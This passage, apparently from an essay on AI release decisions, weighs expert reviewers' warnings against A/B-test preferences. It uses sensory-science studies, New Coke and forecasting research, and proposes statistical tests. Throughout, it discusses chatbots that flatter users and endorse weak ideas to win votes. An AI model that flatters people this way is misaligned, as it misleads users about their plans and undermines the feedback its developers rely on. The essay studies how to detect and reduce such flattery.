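Consumers' ratings of quality also correlated closely with how much they liked the product. A developer that asks users which reply is "better", instead of which they like more, may therefore get much the same answer and still be measuring liking rather than quality.

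### Expert and lay readers of AI prose

The same disagreement has appeared over AI writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers and three AI models (GPT‑4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) were given the same instructions to imitate 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then chose between human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

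In a second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT‑4o, which means they trained it further, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The paper gives its results as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than the choices behind them. If readers pick the AI excerpt with probability p, the odds ratio in a two-way choice like this one is

(p / (1 − p))²

The trained writers' odds ratio of 0.13 for quality therefore means they chose the AI's prose about 27% of the time. The table converts all the results this way.

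| How often readers chose the AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, better written | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted AI, closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned AI, better written | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned AI, closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

A publisher that gave the trained writers a veto would have rejected the prompted AI's prose, although general readers slightly preferred it to the human work. The writers also agreed with one another on quality much more than the general readers did (kappa of 0.41 versus 0.08), so their verdict would have looked more trustworthy. In a larger New York Times quiz, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, 54% of more than 86,000 readers also preferred the AI passages.

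But the second round complicates the case against experts. The writers had marked down prose that sounded like AI, partly because it was full of clichés, while general readers hardly minded. Fine-tuning removed most of these mannerisms. An automatic detector recognised 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-generated but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. With their objections addressed, the writers now preferred the AI's prose, and general readers preferred it by a wider margin than before. Fine-tuning altered much more than the clichés, however, so we can't conclude from the study that addressing the experts' objections made the prose more popular.

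The writers were also comparing AI with work by people trained in the same tradition as them, which may have suited their taste. But clichés are easier to forgive in 450 words than in a whole novel, and general readers might come to agree with the experts after a few hundred pages. People who use a chatbot every day read far more of its prose than that.

### An anecdote about GPT‑4.5

When OpenAI released GPT‑4.5 in February 2025, Andrej Karpathy, one of the company's founding members, ran an informal poll on X asking people whether they preferred the new model's answers to five humorous prompts or an older model's. The older model won four of the five. According to TBPN Digest's *GPT-4.5 reviewed* (2025), Karpathy thought GPT‑4.5 was better on all five and attributed the difference to "high taste".

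This is only an anecdote. One person chose the five prompts, and anyone who saw the post could vote. Even if the two models were equally funny overall, the older one would win at least four of the five prompts about 19% of the time. *Introducing GPT-4.5* also gives the new model win rates of 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% over GPT‑4o in comparisons OpenAI had run itself.

Karpathy's explanation of the vote appealed to taste. In *On GPT-4.5*, Mowshowitz argues that taste is real but that the word can easily become circular, meaning whatever people with taste prefer. Mowshowitz liked the new model's writing in general, yet he agreed with the public on four of the five prompts. If an expert explains every lost vote by the voters' lack of taste, no vote can count as evidence against the expert's opinion.

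Still, some qualities take attention to notice. A commenter on the version of *On GPT-4.5* posted to the forum LessWrong reported switching preference after looking more closely at other examples. If many users did the same after a few weeks with a model, it would be fair to say the experts had noticed a quality before users did, but if users kept their original preference, the experts would simply have different taste.

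### Where liking settles the question

People eat cheese and drink wine largely for pleasure, and no expert can show that someone is mistaken about enjoying a soft cheese. Expert standards did badly in these studies because the researchers compared them with what consumers enjoyed, which consumers know best. The beef tasters had authority over tenderness and flavour for the same reason, but they could not have tasted whether the meat carried salmonella.

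A chatbot's replies can also be false or harmful, and cheese graders' poor record of predicting what people like is no reason to ignore a pharmacist who objects to a dose. A developer can tell these cases apart from matters of taste by asking whether users would still like a reply if they knew everything relevant about it. Users would usually still like a joke, but not a wrong tax calculation, however clearly the model explained it, or praise for a hopeless business plan, which they enjoy only while they believe it.

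Developers can't tell every user everything relevant, but they can approximate the test by marking the false statements in a sample of replies, showing the marked replies to one group of raters and the unmarked ones to another, and comparing the votes. If a version wins only when its errors are unmarked, its popularity doesn't justify releasing it.

### Tone, humour, length and warmth

Much of what reviewers object to falls between pure taste and clear error. Humour is closest to pure taste, so if users laugh, a reviewer who finds the jokes feeble has little to complain about. Reviewers may also be more tired of a joke than users are, because they have read it in hundreds of transcripts. But a regular user may eventually read it just as often, which a short A/B test would miss. Humour can also do harm when the user is grieving or can't tell whether the model is joking.

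Users' preferences about reply length deserve weight because only users know how much time they have and how much explanation they need. An expert may find a reply bloated because they already understand the subject. But a long reply looks thorough at a glance, and a user comparing two replies may vote before reading either to the end. Meta's chatty variant of Llama 4 did well in this kind of comparison. Staff can test part of this dispute by having people answer a question using each version's replies, then measuring how long they take and how often they are right. If the longer replies work as well and users like them, the reviewers' preference for brevity is a matter of taste.

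Tone is a harder case because friendliness and flattery often occur together. For GPT‑5, released in August 2025, OpenAI cut the share of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% and also made the model less effusive and less fond of emojis. Users complained, and VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind-test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that the company then promised a "warmer and friendlier" model and added four personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI said all four met its internal standard on sycophancy. On this account, OpenAI let users choose the model's manner but set the limit on flattery itself. That approach is reasonable if its tests can distinguish warmth from flattery.

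Soothing and endorsement can probably be separated. Cheng and colleagues' participants rewarded endorsement more than a warm tone, and Chi and colleagues found soothing and endorsement almost unrelated. A model can therefore comfort someone after a quarrel without telling them they were right.

Emotional warmth raises a further worry even when everything the model tells the user is true, because a lonely person may feel better after each conversation but gradually come to rely on the model instead of other people. Reviewers have reason to raise this, since session ratings won't reveal it. But the comfort may be worth having for someone awake and frightened at three in the morning, and a reviewer reading the transcript is badly placed to judge how much it is worth. Measuring the risk requires evidence about users' later lives.

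### The charge of paternalism

Experts who veto a popular model can be accused of paternalism, which means overriding people's choices for their own good. Adults choose their own films, friends and newspapers, including many that someone else would consider bad for them. It is hard to see why a dozen employees of a technology company should decide how warmly a model may talk to them. Those employees also tend to have similar educations and the same profession, so their idea of good manners may be that of a narrow group. One person quoted by Mowshowitz saw "supreme arrogance" in the talk of high taste around GPT‑4.5.

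The cheese graders who marked down doughy texture presumably believed they were protecting customers, but many of those customers wanted softer cheese.

Defenders of the reviewers can answer that correcting a false belief does not override anyone's choice. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound wants an accurate answer, and a model that flatters them doesn't give one, even if they give the reply a thumbs-up. Users in an A/B test don't choose their version either, and someone at the company has to pick a default in any case. Flattery can also affect people other than the user. When a model assures one partner in a quarrel that they were right, the other partner has to deal with the consequences.

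This reply is convincing for falsehoods and for harm to other people, but reviewers could stretch it to cover anything they dislike, because almost any objection to style can be rephrased as concern for users' deeper interests. A fair safeguard is to make reviewers name the false belief or harm they expect, specifically enough for someone else to check. For example, they could object that users will think their plan is better than it is. If their objection is only that users deserve better prose, the users' preference should prevail.

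The hardest case is an adult who knows that a model flatters, understands the risks and wants it anyway. The argument against paternalism is strongest here because the user is not deceived. A developer may still decline to build a model it isn't proud of, and the user can look elsewhere. But the developer should then defend the decision as a choice about what it wants to sell, not as a finding about what its users want.

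## Finding out why reviewers and users disagree

When reviewers and users first disagree, a release team rarely knows whether the cause is a difference in taste or a real fault in the model. Suppose users prefer a candidate version in 57% of comparisons with the current one, while six reviewers complain that it praises people too much. Either result may be due to chance. Users may not notice the extra praise, or they may enjoy it. The 57% may be an average of two groups who want opposite things. Users may like the candidate this week and tire of it within a month. Or the reviewers may be judging by personal taste. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and each needs a different test.

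Before running any of them, staff should check that both groups judged the same thing. Engineers sometimes change a candidate or its system prompt between the expert review and the A/B test. The two groups may also have used the model differently. If reviewers held long personal conversations while most users asked for recipes, both groups may be right about what they saw.

### Repeating both measurements

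The panel should score a fresh set of transcripts without knowing which version produced them. Reviewers tend to complain after seeing a few bad conversations, so the fault will often look milder in a new sample even if it is real.

Suppose the panel scores 40 transcripts from each version for unearned praise, and the scores within each version have a standard deviation of 2 points. The margin of error for the difference between the versions is

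1.96 × 2 × √(1/40 + 1/40)

or about 0.9 points. If the candidate's average is really 4 and the current version's is 1.5, the repeat should show a gap of roughly 2.5. A gap close to zero would suggest that the first complaint was due to chance, or to reviewers knowing which version was new.

Staff should also repeat the preference test with new users. If the 57% came from 100 comparisons, its margin of error is almost 10 points, and users may have no preference. With 2,000 comparisons, the margin is about 2 points, and a second test should give a similar figure.

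### Testing whether users notice

To find out whether ordinary users can perceive the fault, staff show each of 200 people a pair of replies to the same prompt, one from each version, and ask which contains more praise. Guessing would produce about 100 correct answers, and 113 or more would be unlikely by chance. If a share d of people notice the difference and the rest guess, the expected share of correct answers is

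d + (1 − d) / 2

so 130 correct answers out of 200 would mean that about 30% of people noticed.

This test is easier than ordinary use because it tells people what to look for. If they still can't spot the praise, it probably isn't why they prefer the candidate. If they can, they might overlook it in a real conversation, so it helps to ask a separate group how the two replies differ, without mentioning the praise.

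If users can't perceive a change in tone, it hardly matters, but a factual error still does.

### Relating the fault to users' choices

If users do notice the praise, the next step is to find out whether it wins their votes. The panel scores the replies that users compared, without knowing which ones won. An analyst then fits a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a choice between two options:

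log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × (difference in praise) + c × (difference in accuracy)

Here p is the probability that a user chooses the candidate's reply, and each difference is the candidate's score minus the current version's. The coefficients b and c measure how strongly praise and accuracy affect the choice. The constant a is the preference that remains when the two replies score the same on both.

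A 57% win rate makes the left-hand side 0.28. Suppose the candidate's replies score 2.5 points higher for praise and no higher for accuracy. If b is 0.11 and a is close to zero, praise accounts for nearly all of the preference, since 0.11 × 2.5 is about 0.28. If b is zero and a is 0.28, users prefer the candidate for some other reason, and the developer could probably remove the praise without losing their approval.

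A regression can mislead if replies with more praise are also longer or clearer, so a direct experiment is more convincing. Staff delete only the unearned praise from the candidate's replies, then ask new users to choose between the edited replies and the current version's. If the win rate falls from 57% to 50%, the praise accounted for the candidate's lead. This would not be surprising, since people in several experiments preferred some agreement to none.

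### How preference mapping works

Sensory scientists extend this approach to many products and properties through preference mapping, which relates a trained panel's descriptions to consumers' liking:

1. A trained panel scores every product for each property, and the analyst averages the scores.
2. Consumers rate how much they like the same products.
3. If there are many properties, the analyst combines those that tend to rise and fall together into a few dimensions, often by principal component analysis. This method looks for the weighted combinations of properties that capture the most variation between products.
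4. For each consumer or group, the analyst uses regression to predict liking from the panel's scores. A positive coefficient means that liking rises with the property, and a negative one means that it falls.
5. The analyst groups consumers with similar coefficients and draws a map with products as points and properties as arrows. Another arrow for each group points towards the products it likes.
6. The analyst checks the map by predicting how much people will like a product that was not used to build it.

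*Sensory analysis and consumer acceptance of 140 high-quality extra virgin olive oils* (Valli, Bendini and colleagues, 2013) applies the method to a real disagreement. A trained Swiss panel found no defects in any of the 140 oils, and its scores for harmony (complexity and balance) and persistency put 63 of them in an "excellent" class. Each oil was also rated from 1 to 9 by 68 visitors to a Zurich food fair, and only 27 oils averaged 6 or more.

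The map showed where the two groups disagreed. Visitors liked sweet oils with a ripe, fruity flavour and disliked bitter and pungent ones, while harmony was almost unrelated to how much they liked an oil. These details are more useful to a producer than a general complaint that the public doesn't appreciate good oil.

Bitterness and pungency were so closely correlated (0.81) that the map can't show which of them people disliked. Praise and agreement could be just as hard to separate in a chatbot. But a developer can build one version that praises more without agreeing more, and another that does the reverse, much more easily than a grower can develop a new kind of olive.

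### An example with five model versions

In this invented example, a panel scored five versions of a model for unearned praise and accuracy, each from 0 to 10. Version C is in service, and version E is the candidate for release. Users also rated how much they liked each version, from 1 to 9. Half of them mainly want personal advice, and half mainly write code.

| Version | Praise | Accuracy | Advice seekers' liking | Programmers' liking | Average liking |
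|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 5.0 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 5.7 |
| C (current) | 5 | 4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| E (candidate) | 9 | 8 | 8.2 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

A regression on the average column gives

liking = 4.2 + 0.3 × accuracy

Praise has a coefficient of zero, so the team might conclude that users don't care about it and that the reviewers are fussing. Separate regressions for the two groups give

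advice seekers' liking = 2.2 + 0.4 × praise + 0.3 × accuracy

programmers' liking = 6.2 − 0.4 × praise + 0.3 × accuracy

A one-point change in praise affects both groups' liking more than a one-point change in accuracy, but one group likes praise and the other dislikes it. Replacing C with E would raise the advice seekers' liking by 2.8 points and lower the programmers' by 0.4, even though E is twice as accurate on the panel's scale.

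The equations also suggest a better candidate, with E's accuracy and C's level of praise. It should score 6.6 in both groups. That would only match E's average, but both groups would like it more than C. Whether a praise score of 5 is acceptable still depends on the behaviour specification.

The average also depends on who takes part. If 70% of the raters were advice seekers, the overall coefficient for praise would be 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4, or +0.16. If 70% were programmers, it would be −0.16. Two properly run tests of the same versions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about praise.

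These numbers fit the equations exactly because they are invented. Five versions are too few for a reliable regression on even two properties, so a real team would need to test more versions or analyse choices between individual replies, as described above.

### Finding the groups

Real groups with opposite tastes are common, and an average across them may describe hardly anyone. The cheese buyers wanted different textures, and people also disagree about sugar. *Liking for Sweet Taste, Sweet Food Intakes, and Sugar Intakes* describes a quick way to sort people into "sweet likers", "sweet dislikers" and a group whose liking rises with sweetness and then falls. Each person rates a 10-millilitre sample of a very strong sugar solution. *Quantifying Sweet Taste Liker Phenotypes* found that differences in hunger and thirst did not explain the three patterns.

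Users seem to be divided over flattery too. In *I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits*, Caddy (2026) describes finding AI's constant praise annoying and then meeting people who loved it. This anecdote can't show how large either group is, but it gives a release team a reason to find out.

Staff can split the preference data by conversation length, language and how often the person uses the model, as well as by topic. If reviewers and users disagree because different groups of users have opposite preferences, some groups will clearly favour the candidate and others the current version.

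Asking people what they like is less reliable. In *Virgin olive oil sensory properties*, Predieri, Medoro and colleagues (2013) asked consumers whether they preferred strong or weak fruitiness, and strong or weak bitterness and pungency, then had them taste and rate four oils. The ratings matched their stated preferences for bitterness and pungency, but those who said they liked fruitiness did not generally give higher scores to the oils that a trained panel had found fruitier. Similarly, a user who asks for "honest feedback" may vote for responses that offer praise.

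An analyst can also use a program to group users by their choices. These programs find groups even in random data, so the analyst should form the groups from half of each person's choices and check that the groups still differ in the other half.

### Extending the trial

A preference that comes from novelty should weaken with use. The developer can test for this by giving some users the candidate for several weeks and occasionally asking them to compare its reply with the current version's. If the preference fades, the candidate's win rate might fall from 57% in the first week to 53% in the second and 48% by the fourth.

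The analyst should follow up everyone who started, including those who stopped using the candidate. Otherwise the users who tired of it most will be missing from the figures, and it will seem to have stayed popular. To check why the win rate fell, the analyst can start a second group a month later. If that group's first-week win rate is also 57%, the first group's rate probably fell because users had become familiar with the candidate, rather than because people were asking different things.

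Longer trials may also help a candidate, because people who are used to the current version sometimes dislike any change at first.

Testing people in their own surroundings loses little. In *Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics*, Cheung, Kramer and colleagues (2022) had 21 adults find their preferred level of sugar on separate days, in a laboratory and at home. The results were about equally repeatable in both places. But repeatable ratings may still predict behaviour poorly. *Sweet Taste as a Predictor of Dietary Intake*, a systematic review, found that ratings of liking were more closely related to what people ate than other taste measures were, though not consistently.

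### New Coke and the limits of short tests

In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced the recipe of its main drink after one of the largest taste tests ever run, and had to bring the old recipe back within three months. The case shows how much a short blind test can leave out. Both the favourable test results and the protests came from consumers, so it is not an example of consumers disagreeing with a trained panel.

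Pepsi had been gaining on Coca-Cola for years, and blind tests suggested that people preferred its sweeter taste. Coca-Cola developed a sweeter recipe and surveyed more than 190,000 consumers in 25 cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coke Fans in a Fizz Over New Formula*. Tasters preferred the new recipe to the old by 55% to 45% in blind tests, and 61% chose it when they knew they were drinking Coke. Chance can't explain these results, because the margin of error would have been about 0.7 points even if only a tenth of those people had compared the final recipe with the old one.

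The company launched the new drink on 23 April and stopped making the old one. By June its hotline was receiving 1,500 calls a day, up from 400 before the change, according to Coca-Cola's *New Coke*. Levy and Young (2020), in *Promise, Trust and Betrayal*, give a peak of 8,000 a day and a total of 400,000, but one of their dates for the rise in calls is before the launch, so those figures need some caution. Greenwald reported in Time magazine in July 1985, in *Coca-Cola's Big Fizzle*, that sales were flat over the Fourth of July weekend. The company announced the return of the old recipe as Coca-Cola Classic 79 days after the launch, and sold it alongside the new one.

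One popular explanation is how little people drank in the taste tests. In *Blink* (2005), Malcolm Gladwell argued that a sweeter drink may win on a first sip but become cloying over a whole can. A former PepsiCo product developer told him that home tests sometimes reversed the results of sip tests. If this happened with New Coke, people liked it at first but less as they drank more.

But the protests began too soon for sip size to be the main cause. Levy and Young report more than 1,000 calls a day within a week of the launch, and the Los Angeles Times quoted people in Orange County who were furious before the drink had reached their shops. Sip size may still have reduced repeat sales. Neither Greenwald nor Levy and Young mention a trial in which people drank full cans at home for several weeks. Such a trial would have shown how much sip size mattered.

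People may also have been attached to the old drink for reasons other than its taste. Gay Mullins, who founded a group to bring it back, chose the new recipe in two blind tests, according to Greenwald. Levy and Young describe two later experiments in which labels affected ratings more than taste did. Regular Coke drinkers rated drinks labelled "Coke" higher than those labelled "New Coke", while other people did the opposite. By then the protests had made the new name notorious, so the experiments can't show how people would have reacted to it before the launch.

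Attachment to the name doesn't fully explain the anger either. In Coca-Cola's own tests, telling people they were drinking Coke made them keener on the new recipe. But the company had not made clear that the old recipe would disappear. Ira Herbert, its head of marketing, told Greenwald that it hadn't explained this "graphically enough". Levy and Young cite a 1988 paper by Ringold, who attributed the anger to psychological reactance, the tendency to resent losing a freedom and to value it more once it is gone.

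Coca-Cola's research contained a warning. According to a reference article by EBSCO, about 12% of those who favoured Coke said they would be distressed if it were no longer available. Executives expected to lose half of these people and to make up the loss with Pepsi drinkers. They seem to have treated the 12% only as lost sales, without considering how loudly these people could complain.

The evidence best supports a combination of attachment and loss of choice. We can't tell how much each contributed, because Coca-Cola changed the recipe and withdrew the old one at the same time. The protests subsided once both drinks were available, which fits the loss-of-choice explanation. But Classic was soon far outselling the new recipe, so losing the option was not people's only objection.

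### Telling users what changed

AI developers often withdraw the old version of a model when they release a new one, and people in an A/B test usually don't know that their votes may help to remove it. Before replacing a model, staff can describe the change to a random half of the users, say whether the old version will remain available, and ask which version they would choose. The other half make the same choice without this information.

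For the candidate that praises too much, the description might be "This version gives more compliments, including for weak ideas." If the informed users' preference for it drops from 57% to 42%, many people liked the praise only because they thought it was sincere. If it stays at 57%, the preference is probably one they endorse.

The wording of the description strongly affects how people vote, since many more would vote for "encouragement" than for "flattery". A reviewer who objects to the candidate and a colleague who supports it should agree on the description and include an example reply. Hearing about any change may make people wary, so staff can also tell a third group about a trivial change to check for this.

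Telling users about the old version's withdrawal separately from the change in behaviour would help avoid the problem with New Coke. Keeping both versions available may be enough if users turn against the candidate only when they learn that the old one will go, but it does not remove the fault if they turn against it as soon as they learn about the compliments.

### Checking the complaint against the specification

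The last possibility is that the reviewers are enforcing their own taste. To check this, someone outside the panel reads the written complaint, without the reviewers' names, and looks for a passage in the behaviour specification that the replies violate. This would be easy for unearned praise in ChatGPT, because the Model Spec rules out sycophancy. A complaint that the model uses too many exclamation marks may not match any passage.

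If the replies violate the specification, the reviewers' complaint is more than personal taste, even if users like the replies. If no passage applies, the specification may have a gap, so staff should test for whatever false belief or harm the reviewers expect. If the reviewers can't name one and informed users still prefer the candidate, the objection is probably a matter of taste.

As another check, staff can mix the candidate's replies with replies from earlier versions that contain the same feature and that the panel approved. If reviewers still accept the feature in the older replies but reject it in the candidate's, they may be objecting to something else that they have not yet been able to describe.

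Style rules can also become outdated, like a cheese grader's list of defects. If informed users consistently disagree with one, it may need changing.

### Matching the cause to the next step

The checks for shared conditions, noise and the specification are quick, so they should come first. An extended trial takes the longest, so it is worth starting early if staff suspect that novelty or dependence explains the result.

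| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in one measure | Repeat the blind review and the preference test with new transcripts and users | The panel's gap or the users' preference disappears | Set aside the result that did not repeat |
| A difference users don't notice | Ask ordinary users which of two replies has more of the property | Correct answers are close to 50% | Disregard a trivial difference in style; investigate errors and harms directly |
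| A fault users notice and like | Relate panel scores to choices, then remove the fault and ask again | Users choose replies with more of the fault, and the win rate falls without it | Remove the fault, keep the other improvements and retest |
| Groups with opposite preferences | Map preferences and split results by group and use | Coefficients or win rates point in opposite directions | Look for a version that suits both groups, or offer a choice of manner within the specification |
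| A liking that fades | Follow the same users for several weeks | The win rate falls with use and starts high again in a new group | Rely on the later results |
| A preference based on missing information | Tell a random half what changed and whether the old version will go | Informed users are much less keen | Fix the fault, or keep the old version available if its loss is the objection |
| Reviewers' private taste | Check the complaint against the specification and ask what harm they expect | No passage applies, no harm is found, and informed users still prefer the candidate | Follow the users' preference and clarify the panel's instructions |

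## How much a reviewer's warning should count

The tests that separate a real fault from a difference in taste can take weeks, and some will be inconclusive. Meanwhile, the release team has to decide how much to trust the reviewers' warning. That depends mainly on how often the panel has warned about versions that turned out to be faulty, and how often it has warned about versions that turned out to be fine.

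### What a flag is worth

Suppose that 5% of a developer's updates have a serious fault, and that the panel flags 70% of the faulty updates and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, 50 are faulty, and the panel flags 35 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 130 flagged updates, 35 are faulty, so a flagged update has a 27% chance of having a serious fault.

It is often easier to do this with odds:

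odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the share of faulty updates the panel flags divided by the share of sound updates it flags, which is 0.70 / 0.10, or 7. A flag therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by 7, from 1:19 to 7:19, which is again a probability of 27%.

If the panel flags 40% of sound updates instead of 10% while catching just as many faults, the likelihood ratio falls to 1.75, and a flag raises the probability of a fault to only about 8%. A reviewer who objects to nearly every release will have objected to the bad ones too, and colleagues may remember this as foresight.

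Even with the better panel, nearly three flags in four are false alarms, because sound updates are much more common than faulty ones. A flag is still informative, since a flagged update has a 27% chance of a serious fault, compared with 1.7% (15 out of 870) for an unflagged one. Whether 27% is high enough to stop a release depends on how much harm would come from releasing a faulty update and from holding back a sound one.

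The result also depends on the chance of a serious fault before review. That chance was probably higher for HH than for a routine update, because HH used a new reward signal. If it was 20%, the same flag raises it to 64%.

### Adding the A/B result

A favourable A/B test also has a likelihood ratio, which is the share of faulty updates that win such tests divided by the share of sound updates that win them. If both kinds win 80% of the time, the ratio is 1 and a win is no evidence about whether an update is faulty. If faulty updates win 40% of the time and sound ones still win 80%, the ratio is 0.5 and a win halves the odds of a fault. Updates that make the model flatter users might win more often than sound ones, in which case a win should make the team slightly more worried.

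| Evidence | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5% |
| Flag from a panel that flags 10% of sound updates | 7 | 27% |
| Flag from a panel that flags 40% of sound updates | 1.75 | 8% |
| First panel's flag and an A/B win, if 80% of both kinds win | 7 × 1 | 27% |
| The same, if 40% of faulty updates win | 7 × 0.5 | 16% |
| The same, if 90% of faulty updates win | 7 × 1.125 | 29% |

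Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two signals are independent once we know whether the update is faulty. Faulty updates that the panel flags must be as likely to win the A/B test as faulty updates that it misses, and sound updates that it flags must be as likely to win as sound updates that it passes.

This may well be false. Suppose faulty updates win 60% of their A/B tests overall. The panel is good at spotting flattery, which users like, so the faulty updates it flags win 80% of the time. The faulty updates it misses rarely win because they have faults that annoy users, such as clumsy replies in a language no reviewer speaks. After a flag and an A/B win, multiplication would put the probability that an update is faulty at 22%, but the correct figure is still 27%.

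The assumption is even less safe with several reviewers. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 7, would raise the probability from 5% to 72%. If the second reviewer objected only after hearing the first, the second flag adds nothing. It is safer to treat the panel as one source and measure how often the group flags updates.

### Keeping a record

These calculations depend on accurate rates, which a developer can't get from memory. Before each launch, and before seeing the A/B results, every reviewer should log the probability that the version has a serious fault, the fault they expect and the transcripts that worry them. Reviewers with no objection should also make an entry, or the log will omit the faults they missed. The developer can then count any probability above a fixed level, say 20%, as a flag.

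The developer must also define a serious fault in advance. Otherwise, almost any launch will produce enough complaints for a reviewer to claim that their warning was right. For example, a version might count as seriously faulty if, within 90 days of launch, staff withdraw it because of its behaviour or an audit finds at least twice the previous rate of unearned praise. Someone who has not seen the reviewers' forecasts should apply the definition.

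*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a British retailer that never defined what its staff were predicting. When the forecasters raised their software's sales figures, the average error went from 32% to 65%. They were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, rather than how much the shops would probably sell. Reviewers could misunderstand one another in the same way if one gives a 30% chance of a breach of the behaviour specification and another gives a 30% chance of a public outcry.

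Staff also need to record the reasons for each warning. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons for changing forecasts, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. These reasons would let a release panel score precise and vague warnings separately. Suppose the panel names a specific fault in 40% of faulty updates and 2% of sound ones, and reports only vague unease about another 30% of faulty updates and 8% of sound ones. An update then has a 51% chance of a serious problem if the panel names a fault, and about a 16% chance if it reports only vague unease. With such a record, OpenAI could have roughly estimated the chance of a serious problem from the warning that its model "felt off".

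The usual way to score stated probabilities is the Brier score:

(stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the version had a serious fault and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A reviewer who gave a faulty version a 60% chance of being faulty scores 0.16, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. When 5% of updates are faulty, someone who writes "5%" every time will average 0.0475, so a reviewer must average less than that to add anything. The panel that flags 70% of faulty updates and 10% of sound ones would average about 0.040, which is only slightly better, even if it stated exactly the right probability each time.

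It would take far too long to detect such a difference from launches alone. OpenAI makes about five major updates a year, so if 5% were seriously faulty, a panel would see one faulty update every four years on average. A developer can collect evidence faster by having reviewers forecast the results of offline tests on many candidates, including those it never intends to launch, and by asking them about each possible fault separately.

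### Versions that never launch

If the developer blocks every version that the panel flags, it will never learn which warnings were right. In the example of 1,000 updates, the developer would launch 870 and find that 15 were faulty, but it could not tell whether the 130 blocked updates included 35 faulty ones or none. The panel could therefore go on believing that it had prevented faulty releases, even if it had objected at random.

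Repairs cause a similar problem. If a reviewer warns about flattery, engineers remove it and the launch goes well, the log should not count the warning as a false alarm. Staff need to score the version the reviewer saw, for example by running a sycophancy test on it before the repair. They should also examine some unflagged versions as closely as the flagged ones. Otherwise they will find more faults wherever the panel has told them to look, and the panel will seem better than it is.

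Seeded models, which have a planted fault, help fill the gap. Engineers mix them with the genuine candidates and with versions that have been in service for months without serious trouble, and don't tell the reviewers which is which. This doesn't require releasing the faulty models to users.

Suppose a panel flags 28 of 40 seeded faulty models and 4 of 40 sound ones. The estimated likelihood ratio is 7, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.7 to 18. The probability that a flagged model is faulty could therefore be anywhere from 12% to 49%. That range is wide, but the data are enough to rule out worthless warnings, which would have a likelihood ratio of 1.

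Engineers can plant only faults they have thought of, and a planted fault may be more obvious than one that appears by accident, which would make the panel seem better at finding faults than it is. Reviewers who know that half the models are faulty will also flag more of them, so seeded models should be only a small share of what they see in any month. Data on how common serious faults are among real updates has to come from launches, not seeded models.

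### The poor record of overrides

A panel that wants to hold back an update with good test results is asking the company to trust human judgement over measurement. Psychologists have studied this choice since the 1950s. They compare clinical prediction, in which a person considers the available facts and forms an overall judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a fixed formula combines the facts.

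In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human predictions with those made by formulas. Most of the human judges were clinical psychologists, and they predicted outcomes such as academic success and violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

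In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared formulas with human judgment, mostly in psychology and medicine, and found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. By Kahneman and Klein's count, the formula did better in 63 of these studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65.

Inconsistency explains much of the difference. In 1970 Goldberg reported an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted a formula to predict each clinician's diagnoses, then tested both the formula and the clinician on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on. They used no information that the clinicians lacked, but they always produced the same diagnosis for the same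 profile.

These studies mainly count against combining all the evidence in one's head, which an executive at a launch meeting is as likely to do as a reviewer. Expert reviewers can still supply inputs to a formula, such as a panel's score for unearned praise. A developer with enough past cases could fit a simple formula to the panel's scores, the offline evaluations and the A/B results, and use its output as the starting point for discussion.

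Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied hiring managers who overruled a test. Fifteen firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red, but managers were free to ignore the rating. The test was useful, since workers hired after its introduction stayed about 25% longer. Longer stays mattered to the firms because half of all workers left within 99 days, and the first weeks were paid training.

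The researchers then looked at 91,000 hires by 445 managers. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired an applicant over a higher-rated one who went without a job. Managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even compared with managers at the same location. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have had better hires.

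No one sees how a rejected applicant would have done in the job, or how a blocked update would have done after release. Hoffman and colleagues partly solved this problem by following applicants whom a manager had passed over one month but who were hired later. Green applicants who had been passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants whom managers had chosen ahead of them. They stayed only 4% longer than the yellow applicants chosen ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the firms that measured output per hour, managers who made more exceptions did not get more productive workers, so they weren't giving up longer stays in exchange for faster work.

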